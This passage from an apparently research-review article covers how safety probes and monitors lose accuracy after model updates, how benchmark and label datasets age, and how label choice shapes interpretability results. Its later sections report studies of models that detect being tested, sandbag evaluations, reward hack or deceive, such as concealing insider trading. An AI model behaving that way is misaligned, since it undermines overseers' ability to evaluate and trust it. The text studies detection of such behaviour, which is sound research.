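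Realigning a probe does not replace checking its threshold. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting the matrix, each in 27 tests, nine of them on models they had fine-tuned themselves. One method left the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every test, and the other did so in 13. Duan's success with all 111 probes was measured by AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, so a team that realigns or refits a probe should still check the threshold afterwards.

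Shire and Kim fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B on either general instructions or safety data. After 100 steps, the probe's false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.4 times its target for general instructions and 10.5 times for safety data. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. An update that makes a model safer could therefore also cause its monitor to block far more legitimate requests.

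Counting how many stored harmless prompts exceed the old threshold works well as a routine check. Across 156 tests at different layers, Shire and Kim found that this count caught 94% of the changes in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and wrongly flagged 11% of the other cases. A check based on Duan's AUROC criteria caught 2% of the changes. But the count doesn't measure how many harmful prompts the probe now misses, so a team also needs to keep labelled harmful examples.

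### Larger models and longer outputs

All of these experiments used open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and compared versions within one family. Developers of the most capable models have published little about whether updates affect their probes in the same way. Anthropic observed that the causal effects of individual features in Claude Mythos often changed during later training, according to a passage from its system card quoted in the LessWrong post *a necessity check for linear safety probes*. This finding concerns what happens when someone alters a feature, so it is more relevant to steering than to detection.

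The probes also mostly read prompts. In a small check of 12 cases, Duan found that probes reading the model's responses lost 0.082 AUROC after an update, while probes reading prompts lost 0.030. The prompt is the same text before and after an update, but an updated model may write a different response. Monitors for long reasoning or for agents that act over many steps read mainly what the model has written, so they could lose accuracy faster after an update than most of these results suggest.

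## How long language datasets stay useful

Refitting a probe or resetting its threshold helps only while the labelled examples are still good. One way to describe how long they stay good is a dataset's half-life. This could mean the time until half of a set of benchmarks no longer show differences between the best models, half of a dataset's users have left, or half of its labels are wrong.

A dataset can stay popular and still separate models after some of its answers have gone out of date. TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, is an example. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that it still separated leading models to some extent. It was also gaining users. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) counted over 1,000 citations of it in 2024 alone. But they also found that by July 2025, about 37% of its answers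 to time-sensitive questions no longer matched the current answers.

### Sixty benchmarks, 29 of them saturated

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks, most of them from reports that large developers publish with their models. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models have statistically indistinguishable scores and the best score is near the highest achievable. If the top scores are indistinguishable but not near that limit, they call the benchmark stagnated, because better models may still get distinguishable scores.

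To measure this, they take the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$ on a test with $n$ questions, estimate the uncertainty in the difference, and turn the result into an index between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}},\qquad S=\exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right)$$

On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. This one-point gap is about 0.3 times the uncertainty of 3.4 percentage points, which gives a saturation index of 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

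To calculate this uncertainty, Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of $n$ instead of the usual $n$, so that the index depends less on the size of the test. With the usual formula, the index for MATH-500 would be 0.14, which they would class as low, even though the gap between the models would still not be statistically significant.

The index also has no separate term for how close scores are to the ceiling. LiveBench, which its developers update regularly to keep test questions out of training data, had an index of 0.99 even though the top models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation. The count of high-index benchmarks therefore includes some that models have not mastered.

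That number was 29 of 60, including 14 with very high saturation. To look for causes, 23 researchers annotated each benchmark. Apart from its name and two fields for notes and sources, their form had 14 entries:

- release date, citations and number of examples;
- the top five scores, the best score in the original paper, and whether recent models had taken the test;
- input format, output format and scoring metric;
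- who or what wrote the examples, in which languages, and whether they follow templates;
- whether the test data are public, and any known faults.

Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of evaluation failures, calls the trend suggestive but no basis for a law of benchmark ageing. In a regression on many benchmark properties, age and test size were the most consistently associated with saturation. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the saturation index gives a larger test a lower value for the same scores.

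The paper's abstract claims, more firmly than the results allow, that benchmarks written by experts resist saturation better than crowdsourced ones. The crowdsourced benchmarks were also older, and the paper's final version says only that expert design may help and that age might explain the difference instead.

The abstract also says that hiding the test data gives no protection, and conference slides by Akhtar and Reuel (2026) list private tests among the safeguards that don't work. But only four of the 60 benchmarks in the final version had private tests, down from eight in the preprint. If each had a 48% chance of being saturated, the overall rate, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the four were. Even that result would have been weak evidence that secrecy helps, and the lack of a difference is little evidence either way.

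### Why 29 of 60 gives no half-life

Since 29 is almost half of 60, it is tempting to take the benchmarks' typical age as their half-life. But the same proportion can come from very different lifespans. Suppose that three of six benchmarks saturated at the ages of one, two and four years, and the other three haven't saturated yet. The half-life depends on how old those three are:

| | Other three are six months old | Other three are ten years old |
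|---|---|---|
| Share unsaturated after 1 year | 67% | 83% |
| After 2 years | 33% | 67% |
| After 4 years | 0% | 50% |
| Half-life | 2 years | 4 years |

The percentages come from the Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool of survival analysis:

$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $S(t)$ is the estimated share of benchmarks still unsaturated at age $t$, $d_i$ is the number that saturated at age $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number that had reached that age without saturating. An unsaturated benchmark that is six months old counts toward $n_i$ only up to that age, because nobody knows yet whether it will saturate later.

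Statisticians call such cases censored. *Clinicians' Interpretation and Preferences for Survival Data Visualisation* (2025) gives the example of a leukaemia patient who is still in remission when a study ends. Counting that patient as a relapse would make remissions look too short, and leaving the patient out would discard the months of remission already observed.

Akhtar and colleagues recorded when each benchmark came out but not when it saturated. Their figures by age group resemble a rough survival curve, which the selection of benchmarks distorts. Benchmarks taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports published since 2022. This would exclude older benchmarks that developers had already dropped for being too easy, so the old ones in the sample are probably the more durable ones. Saturation, as measured by the index, can also reverse if a new model pulls ahead,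 whereas the simplest survival analysis would treat it as permanent.

The lifespan would differ under another definition of saturation. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counts a benchmark as saturated once any model has passed 80% accuracy. Of 52 benchmarks, 27 were saturated, including nearly all those from before 2025. MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, passed 80% within three years. Its best score was 43.9% when it came out in 2020, and GPT-4 had scored 86.4% by 2023, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Age matters a lot by this measure, partly because a record score can never go down.

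### Datasets that lose their users, or never find any

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues used Papers With Code, a public collection of benchmark results, to try to follow benchmarks from creation to abandonment. The preprint covered 1,688 benchmarks in computer vision and language, and the final version covers 3,765. Press reports such as The Decoder's *Are we running out of AI benchmarks* still give the preprint's number.

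They separated three reasons why the best score on a benchmark might stop rising: the score has reached its ceiling, the technology has stalled, or researchers have lost interest. They also labelled a benchmark "disbanded" from the year of its last new result. This is their closest measure to a half-life measured in users, but it has the same censoring problem. The number of disbanded benchmarks peaked in 2021, close to the end of the data, so some of them may only have been between results.

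An average lifespan would not describe either the little-used or the most popular language datasets well. Half of the 1,318 language benchmarks had results from fewer than three different dates. Many datasets were therefore never used widely enough for their use to decline. The most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the remaining 90%.

A year earlier, Koch, Denton and colleagues had used the same website to study where datasets come from (*Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, 2021). They grouped papers from 2015 to 2020 by task, such as sentiment analysis or face recognition, and checked whether each dataset had been built for that task or borrowed from another. The table gives the median across tasks.

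| | Share of datasets built for the task | Share of use that was borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 62.5% | 57.8% |
| Computer vision | 53.3% | 71.9% |
| Language | 76.0% | 27.4% |

Language researchers created new datasets more readily than other researchers and borrowed fewer. Koch and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including that text may be easier to collect and label. Across all fields, use became more concentrated on a few datasets over the period, though the trend was less clear in language. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

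Reuse of concept labels looks more like the pattern in computer vision, and cost can't be the main reason, since new examples are so cheap. In the AIhub interview *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch suggested a social reason, that a paper may need a widely recognised dataset to seem legitimate even when a less familiar one would fit better. If so, a dataset's popularity is weak evidence that its labels are still right. Researchers may even keep using a dataset after it is withdrawn. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes one that went offline in June 2019 over privacy concerns, but copies remained available and kept appearing in papers.

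### When the answers change

Jiang and colleagues came closest to measuring how labels become outdated. They took five sets of factual questions, used a language model to find the time-sensitive ones, and searched the web for current answers. SelfAware, from 2023, still lists China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it.

If answers go out of date at a constant rate, and a share $d$ of them is outdated after $t$ years, the half-life is

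$$t_{1/2}=\frac{t\,\ln 2}{-\ln(1-d)}$$

Applying this to the results gives very different half-lives:

| Dataset | Released | Time-sensitive answers outdated by July 2025 | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | July 2017 | 37% | 12 years |
| BoolQ | May 2019 | 64% | 4 years |
| Natural Questions | July 2019 | 24% | 15 years |
| TruthfulQA | May 2022 | 37% | 5 years |
| SelfAware | July 2023 | 28% | 4 years |

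These half-lives are rough and apply only to time-sensitive questions. The calculation counts every mismatch as a fact that changed after release, but some of the old labels were probably wrong from the start, and reviewers judged only about 90% of a sample of the retrieved answers accurate. The BoolQ figure is especially doubtful. Random yes-or-no answers would disagree with the old labels about 50% of the time, so a mismatch of 64% suggests a problem with how the study compared answers.

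Outdated labels distort evaluations most for models with current knowledge. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer but contradicted the old label in 24% of the time-sensitive cases, compared with 10% for Llama-2-7B. Outdated labels could also distort evaluations of truth probes. If a newer model represents "China is the most populous country" as false, a good probe will classify the statement as false, which will be scored as incorrect against the old label.

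Old text can also influence the model directly. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched current facts slightly more often than the old labels, by 2.7 percentage points, but adding the passage made them match the old labels more often, by 12.2 points.

### When the language changes

A dataset can also age because people write differently or about different things. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of change. In covariate shift, the texts change but the right label for any given text stays the same. In label shift, some labels become more or less common. In concept drift, the right label for the same text changes. A monitor needs new examples after covariate shift and new labels after concept drift. Label shift alone doesn't change the false-positive rate, but if harmful requests become rarer, a larger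 share of the alarms will be false.

Holzinger and Colletti trained classifiers on product reviews, scientific abstracts and school portraits up to a given date, then tested them on earlier and later periods. Accuracy fell as the gap in time widened. The most accurate classifiers tended to lose the most, because they relied on specific details that soon changed. Classifiers that kept a pretrained model frozen and trained only a small layer on its output were less accurate at first but declined more gradually. A probe works similarly, so it may lose accuracy more slowly than a classifier trained from scratch. However, the pretrained models in the experiment were much older and smaller than current chat models.

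Some labels become outdated quickly. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) trained a classifier to predict which questions on an online forum would attract engagement. Its AUROC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 within 52 weeks, so by then it ranked questions slightly worse than chance. Forum users' interests are unusually changeable, though, and regular retraining on new data kept the classifier much more stable.

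Safety labels probably stay useful for a length of time somewhere between that of forum engagement labels and that of facts about vocabulary. *HALTT* (2026), which traces hateful terms over more than a century, cites earlier studies in which hate-speech classifiers did much worse on text from periods far from their training data. New slang (covariate shift) doesn't make old labels wrong, but a neutral word becoming a slur (concept drift) does. Ordinary words can change just as abruptly. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) gives as examples "corona" and "vaccine", which began to appear in very different contexts in 2020. A probe for medical topics trained on older text might miss the newer uses.

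### When test data leak into training

Another problem with public datasets is that developers may train new models on them, deliberately or not. Akhtar and colleagues cite several measurements of this. One study estimated that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark examples. In another, GPT-4 and Claude filled in missing parts of test questions more accurately than they should have if they had never seen the questions. A model that has memorised the answers gets a high score without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

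Leakage is less obviously a problem for concept labels, because a probe's developer wants to know how the model represents a text, and it still represents texts it has seen before. But leakage could mislead in at least one common case, when a team combines positive examples from an old public dataset with newly written negative ones. The model may have seen only the positives, so a probe could separate the groups by familiarity rather than by the concept. Using old text for both groups, or new text for both, would avoid this.

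### What carries over to concept labels

A benchmark is saturated when every good model scores about 99% on it, because it can no longer rank them. A probe that scores 0.99 on every model may just mean that all of them represent the concept clearly, which is good for a team that wants to monitor that concept. Duan's refusal probes, for example, scored about that well before any update. The prompts behind them would be a poor way to choose between two good kinds of probe, but a team could still use them to build a monitor or to check it after an update. Saturation is a problem only for people who use concept labels to compare methods, as AxBench does.

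Wrong labels, by contrast, matter for every use. Of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 40 had documented faults, a category that includes wrong answers as well as leakage and bias. How much harm a wrong label does to a probe depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Suppose that a random share $\varepsilon$ of the texts in each group belongs in the other. The difference between the averages becomes

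$$(1-\varepsilon)\mu_{+}+\varepsilon\mu_{-}-\big[(1-\varepsilon)\mu_{-}+\varepsilon\mu_{+}\big]=(1-2\varepsilon)(\mu_{+}-\mu_{-})$$

The concept direction gets shorter but still points the same way, so with enough examples a difference-in-means probe can tolerate many random errors.

Label errors do more harm in the test set than in the training set. If 10% of the test labels are wrong at random, a perfect probe will score an AUROC of only about 0.90. AUROC compares pairs of texts, one labeled positive and one labeled negative. In 81% of pairs, both labels are right and the probe ranks the texts correctly. In 18%, one label is wrong, so both texts belong to the same group and the probe's ranking matches the labels about half the time. In the last 1%, both labels are wrong and the probe's correct ranking counts as a mistake. A team that saw 0.90 might blame the new model or the probe, when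 the remedy is to correct the test labels.

Systematic errors are worse than random ones because they can change the direction a probe learns. Outdated facts are one example, since they cluster in subjects such as populations, office-holders and companies. A probe trained on them might partly learn what people believed in 2022.

The style of the examples can also become dated. Newer models may write, and increasingly read, text that looks different from gpt-4o-mini's examples in Concept500. This would be covariate shift, so the labels would still be correct. It is unknown how much accuracy a probe loses this way, because studies that replaced old examples with new ones also changed other things.

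No study appears to have measured a half-life for concept-label datasets, under any of the three meanings. The closest figures are for factual questions and range from about four to fifteen years. They come from a rough calculation, so they can't simply be applied to labels such as "harmful request" or "mentions gambling". To measure a half-life, researchers would have to recheck the same sample of labels every year or so, record when each concept's error rate passed a preset limit, and treat the concepts still below it as censored.

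## How the choice of labels changes the explanation of one model

Two sets of correct labels can lead researchers to different conclusions about the same model. Researchers measure this by explaining the model twice, with different labelled examples. The best-known experiment of this kind used Broden, a collection of images with labels for over 1,190 concepts.

### Broden

For *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues built Broden to find out what individual neurons in image networks respond to. A neuron here is one of the numbers in an activation, with a value at each position in the image. To build Broden, they combined several existing collections, including ADE20k and Pascal, which contain photographs with outlined objects and parts, then merged synonyms and dropped concepts with fewer than ten images.

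To name a neuron, they marked the positions in all the images where its value was in its top 0.5%. They then compared this marked area $M$ with the area $L$ that people had labelled with a concept:

$$\text{score}=\frac{|M\cap L|}{|M\cup L|}$$

The neuron takes the name of its highest-scoring concept, as long as the score is above 0.04.

Bau and colleagues wanted scores they could compare across networks, but they warned that a neuron would score badly if Broden lacked its concept. Human raters accepted 71% of the names given to neurons in the highest layer and only 37% in the lowest. Bau and colleagues explained that Broden had too few colour and texture labels to describe most low-level neurons.

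Later researchers used Broden mainly because it had labels. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues wrote in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022) that the choice of dataset had been "almost entirely dictated by which datasets have concept labels".

### One scene classifier, two sets of labels

Ramaswamy and colleagues used ADE20k and Pascal separately to explain one network, a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They began with a simple method that predicts the network's answer from the concepts labelled in each image. The concepts with the largest weights form the explanation.

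| Scene | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

Someone who saw only the Pascal explanation might conclude that the network has a strange idea of hockey arenas.

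They then used Bau's method to name 123 neurons with each collection. The two names were very different for 60 of the neurons (69 in the paper's appendix). Neuron 239, for example, was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

A neuron can respond to two unrelated things, but only seven of the 69 neurons scored above 0.04 for both names. This cutoff can miss neurons that do respond to both, because the score depends on how common a concept is. Suppose horses fill 0.01% of the total image area in one collection. Each neuron marks 0.5% of the area, so even one that marked every horse could score at most 0.01/0.5 = 0.02.

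Finally, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained probes on ADE20k and Pascal for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both. The probes worked well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. However, the two directions for the same concept were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.078.

Pascal and ADE20k may produce different explanations because their photographs differ. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

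A small example shows how this could produce perpendicular directions. Suppose a network's activations have two coordinates, one that responds to tables and one that responds to people. If ADE20k's chairs usually stand at tables, its images with chairs might average (3, 1) and its images without them (1, 1). If Pascal's chairs usually have people sitting on them, its averages might be (1, 3) and (1, 1). Subtracting gives the direction (2, 0) for ADE20k and (0, 2) for Pascal. Each direction separates its own dataset's images well, though neither has much to do with chairs. The example in the first section had the same numbers, but there they came from changing the model while keeping the same texts.

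Ramaswamy and colleagues recommended choosing images similar to the network's training data, but worried that labelling the training images themselves might cause overfitting. De Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), in *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, later tested this on networks for traffic signs and artificial pictures of trains. Probes trained entirely on images from the network's training set were about as accurate as probes trained on new images.

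### Concepts that are harder to learn than scenes

An explanation such as "the network recognises bathrooms by their toilets" assumes that the network can detect toilets at least as easily as bathrooms. To test this assumption, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect Broden's concepts from a network's activations. They measured how learnable each concept was by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks positive examples ahead of negative ones, and adjusted it so that they could compare rare and common concepts.

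The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For bathrooms, the five most important concepts were all harder to learn than the scene itself, which scored 43.3%. Toilets scored 39.9%, showers 18.8% and screen doors 9.6%. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs with labels for features such as belly colour, the median score was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

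These results are a good reason to doubt the explanations, but concepts can also be hard to learn because of their labels. Some Broden concepts have barely more than ten images, whereas de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found that probes needed about 250 examples to reach 97% of their best accuracy. They also checked CUB's labels for 11 concepts and found that 18.2% were wrong. Nearly all of these errors were features labeled as present when they were absent. A concept such as "yellow belly" might therefore appear hard to learn even if the network represents it clearly.

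Using CUB's original labels instead of the corrected ones made probes 13.1% less accurate. Adding 20% random errors to the training labels of various datasets lowered accuracy by only 9.3% on average. Some of the larger drop on CUB may come from the test, which also used the original labels, but the errors in those labels were also far from random.

### Scoring SAEs against human labels

The SAE features in earlier sections get their names after training, but researchers can also compare them with existing labels. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for two newer image models, CLIP and DINOv2, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They used CUB's bird attributes and COCO's object labels for everyday scenes. For each concept, they looked for up to three features that together were active on the images labeled with it, then subtracted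 the score of an untrained SAE of the same size from the trained SAE's score.

The SAEs matched the labels much less closely than linear probes on the same activations did. They scored higher on COCO than on CUB, which Klotz and colleagues attribute to COCO's fewer and broader concepts. The best SAE size also differed between the collections. For example, BatchTopK SAEs did best with 512 features on CUB, but on COCO their score held steady or kept rising as the number of features grew. However, Klotz and colleagues trained separate SAEs on each collection, so the labels are not the only possible cause of these differences.

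Klotz and colleagues also tested whether matching features track their concepts. They used an image generator to change one detail of a photograph, such as a bird's belly from solid to striped, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off as expected. For the TopK design on CUB, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but soon responded less reliably to the edits. A feature can therefore match a label just because certain details happen to appear together in the photographs. A poor match is also ambiguous because, as the researchers note, the labels' quality and level of detail limit the score.

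### The same effect in language models

The scene-classifier experiment used a small image network with a 2016 design, and Ramaswamy and colleagues tested each method on only one network. Even so, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) treats the experiment as a warning for language models. Language models' training data is too large to label in full, and any sample may leave out concepts the model uses.

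*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) had already provided some evidence from text. It examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons. In Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs; in Wikipedia sentences, to historical events; and in novels, to people taking things out of pockets and bags. Across four collections of text, the neurons studied had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. The study used no concept labels, so changing the texts was enough to change the explanation.

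Truth probes are a closer parallel to the concept directions from ADE20k and Pascal. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect whether Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly, using seven sets of questions. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and most probes did much worse on other question sets. The exceptions were similar sets, such as two collections of general-knowledge questions whose directions had a similarity above 0.7. Training on six sets did not produce a good probe for the seventh.

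"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for some of these results, since a cosine similarity of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. But *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) also reports nearly orthogonal directions for different tasks.

Other truth probes transfer well. Garg re-examined probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. They were 97% accurate on Spanish translations, while a classifier given only the wording was 49% accurate. But probes trained only on "larger than" statements were at most 55% accurate on "smaller than" statements. They had probably learned something about which number came first, and adding the opposite statements removed that shortcut. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that truth directions from different kinds of statement are more similar in more capable models, so newer models may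 be less sensitive to the choice of examples.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested this sensitivity with a control that the scene-classifier experiment lacked. The probes were meant to detect whether a model distinguishes a test from real use. Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. Each pair introduced the same tasks and gave one difference-in-means direction.

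Directions from the same pair of descriptions but different halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged only 0.37. The disagreement therefore came from the descriptions, not from having too few examples.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that adding an instruction to judge whether a statement is correct changed the truth direction greatly, but different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions. This is probably because true and false statements came with the same instruction, so much of its effect disappears when they are compared. The result is compatible with Noël's, because in that experiment the wording was the difference between positives and negatives.

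The image result also holds for language models, to a degree that depends on the examples. Varied and balanced examples can produce a direction that works on new subjects, but a direction from a single narrow set may mostly reflect that set's wording.

### Separating the model from the labels

If researchers change the model and the labels together, as the RePS team did when moving from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, they can't tell which change altered the result. To find out, they need to test each model with each set of labels, which means four combinations for two models and two label sets. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested two of these, using one model with two label sets.

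Noël's data contain full examples. The table shows how far a probe's AUROC was from 0.5 at its best layer, for two models and two descriptions of ordinary use. The description of a test was the same in every case.

| | Ordinary use described as an agent's task (A) | Ordinary use described as a private chat (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (1) | 0.170 | 0.242 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2) | 0.217 | 0.188 |

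The larger model scores 0.047 higher than the smaller one with the agent description, but 0.054 lower with the chat description. A researcher who tested the smaller model with the agent description and the larger one with the chat description would see an increase of 0.018. With the descriptions swapped, the researcher would see a decrease of 0.025.

Writing $y_{1A}$ for the small model's score with description A, and so on, the design separates three effects:

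$$\text{model effect}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(y_{2A}-y_{1A})+(y_{2B}-y_{1B})\big]$$

$$\text{label effect}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(y_{1B}-y_{1A})+(y_{2B}-y_{2A})\big]$$

$$\text{interaction}=(y_{2B}-y_{1B})-(y_{2A}-y_{1A})$$

Here the model effect is about −0.004, the label effect is 0.022 and the interaction is −0.101. The large interaction means the difference between the models depends on the description, so neither model scores higher under every description.

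Noël picked these descriptions because they gave opposite results, but the problem was widespread. Across four Qwen2.5 models, scores rose with model size for 21 of the 36 pairs and fell for 15. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. These models were small, and a classifier using only word counts separated the two groups in the test set with an AUROC of 0.993, so we may learn little about any model from the scores. The same general pattern appeared in Qwen3 and OLMo-2, though the effects varied in size.

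Two label sets are enough to reveal an interaction but not to average it out. Noël estimates the reliability of a ranking of models from $k$ pairs of descriptions and $n$ groups of tasks as

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{V}{V+\dfrac{D}{k}+\dfrac{T}{n}+\dfrac{R}{kn}}$$

where $V$ is the variance between models, $D$ and $T$ are the variances due to the interactions of model with description and with tasks, and $R$ is the remaining variance. A reliability of 0.80 is the usual standard. One pair and one group of tasks gave 0.018, and an unlimited number of tasks would raise that only to 0.021. About nine pairs would reach 0.80 if the models differed as much as published scores suggest.

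To compare two generations of models this way, a team should use the same kind of probe, the same number of examples and the same rule for choosing a layer in all four combinations of model and label set. Both label sets need to cover the same concepts, or a missing label could look like a change in the model. The team should compare AUROCs or lists of important concepts, because directions from two models with different coordinate systems can't be compared directly. Repeating each test on separate halves of the examples would show how much the results vary by chance.

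This design treats the examples and their labels as a single unit. A team can separate them by relabelling the old examples, as de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues did with the bird photographs. If the labels record each model's own behaviour, the team can at least keep the prompts and labelling rules the same.

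## Whether old labels limit which safety concepts are studied

Labels can affect which questions researchers ask, as well as the answers they get. A researcher who wants to probe for truthfulness can download thousands of labelled statements, but one studying a newer concern may have to write the examples first. This might bias safety research in three ways.

Researchers may concentrate on concepts that already have labels. Showing this would require counting studies of each concept over time and finding that interest rose after the labels appeared, rather than before. A label set may also reduce a broad concept to a few easy cases. This is simpler to test, by training a detector on the set and trying it on other cases of the concept. The most serious possibility is that the existing lists keep researchers from examining important concepts. Evidence for this would be an important concept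 that was missing from the lists, was discovered another way, and would probably have received attention sooner without them.

### Older and newer safety concepts

Truthfulness, toxicity and refusal have had public labels for years. Later concerns include awareness of being tested, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the task's designer didn't intend). The table lists early public label sets for each concept, though there may be earlier ones.

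| Concept | Early public label set | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Wikipedia comments rated by crowd workers | 2017 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA; Azaria and Mitchell's statements | 2022; 2023 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | AdvBench and XSTest | 2023 |
| Awareness of being tested | Situational Awareness Dataset | 2024 |
| Sandbagging | Apollo Research's test scenarios | 2025 |
| Reward hacking | School of Reward Hacks | 2025 |

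These dates fit the idea that researchers study concepts because labels for them already exist, but they would also fit if people made labels for concepts that researchers were already studying. Language models produced insults and falsehoods long before any of them could tell when it was being tested, so people had good reason to label those problems first.

Supporting the argument about crowding would require a count of interpretability studies by concept, which nobody appears to have made. TruthfulQA's thousand or more citations in 2024 are not a substitute, because many come from papers that use it to score models rather than to study their activations. Koch and colleagues showed that use is concentrated on a few datasets, but a field could still cover many concepts with few datasets.

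The short history of research on test awareness is more informative. The 2024 Situational Awareness Dataset includes prompts labelled as either testing or real use. In July 2025, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang et al., 2025) used these prompts and several new sets of contrasting examples to build probes for Llama-3.3-70B. The probe that worked best across different kinds of prompt had an AUROC of 0.816 on the Situational Awareness Dataset. Classifiers based only on prompt length or the number of special characters scored 0.584 and 0.598, so the probe was probably detecting more than either of these.

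Two other papers had reused this work by September. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) ran the contrasting examples through other models and fitted new probes. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) kept the original probe unchanged and used it to make test prompts look more like real ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven new versions of each prompt, and the method kept the one that the probe rated closest to real use.

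Test prompts often look different from ordinary ones. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests often contained more structure and formatting. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (March 2026) examined prompts that had the format of a benchmark question but the context of real use. Standard probes classified over 94% of them as tests. Probes trained on pairs that separated format from context did not have this problem. If the July 2025 probe also relies on format, then *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* was partly selecting for plainer formatting.

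This is a small example of crowding, because two teams used the first convenient labels within two months and may have inherited their flaws. However, the lack of labels had not delayed research on test awareness for long. Nguyen and colleagues trace part of the interest in the subject to 2024, when Claude 3 Opus remarked that an out-of-place sentence in a document was probably a test. The first labels appeared the same year. By August 2026, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* had built its probe from 16 new pairs, matched in style, length and topic. Once researchers have thought of a concept, they can apparently start studying it with very few examples, although finding good negatives takes more care.

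### Deception defined by one instruction

Deception is a broader concept, and researchers have tested more thoroughly how well its labels cover it. In early 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, trained probes to detect strategic deception. They adapted a 2023 set of contrasting instructions and simple facts.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method works. Each example begins with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person "making statements about the world". The model's answer is a simple fact, and the probe learns to tell which instruction came before it. The researchers leave out the last five tokens of the answer, so the probe might see only "The blue whale is the" and can't use the truth of the finished sentence. The label therefore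 records which instruction the model received, not whether it lied.

The probes distinguished honest from deceptive answers with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on Apollo Research's own tests, which included cases where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately failed an evaluation. Labelled examples about whales and similar factual topics thus helped researchers study a much newer concern, which counts against the idea that old labels limit researchers to old topics.

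Natarajan and colleagues then tried the same pair of instructions on Gemma-2-9B, using true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 collection. They tested the probe on ten datasets of more complex deception, including several from MASK, a 2025 benchmark that pressures models to lie. Its mean AUROC was only 0.689.

They also wrote new pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. The table compares the original pair with the new pair that worked best on each test set.

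| Test set | Original pair | Best new pair |
|---|---|---|
| Lies to win a persuasion game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK: disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK: repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
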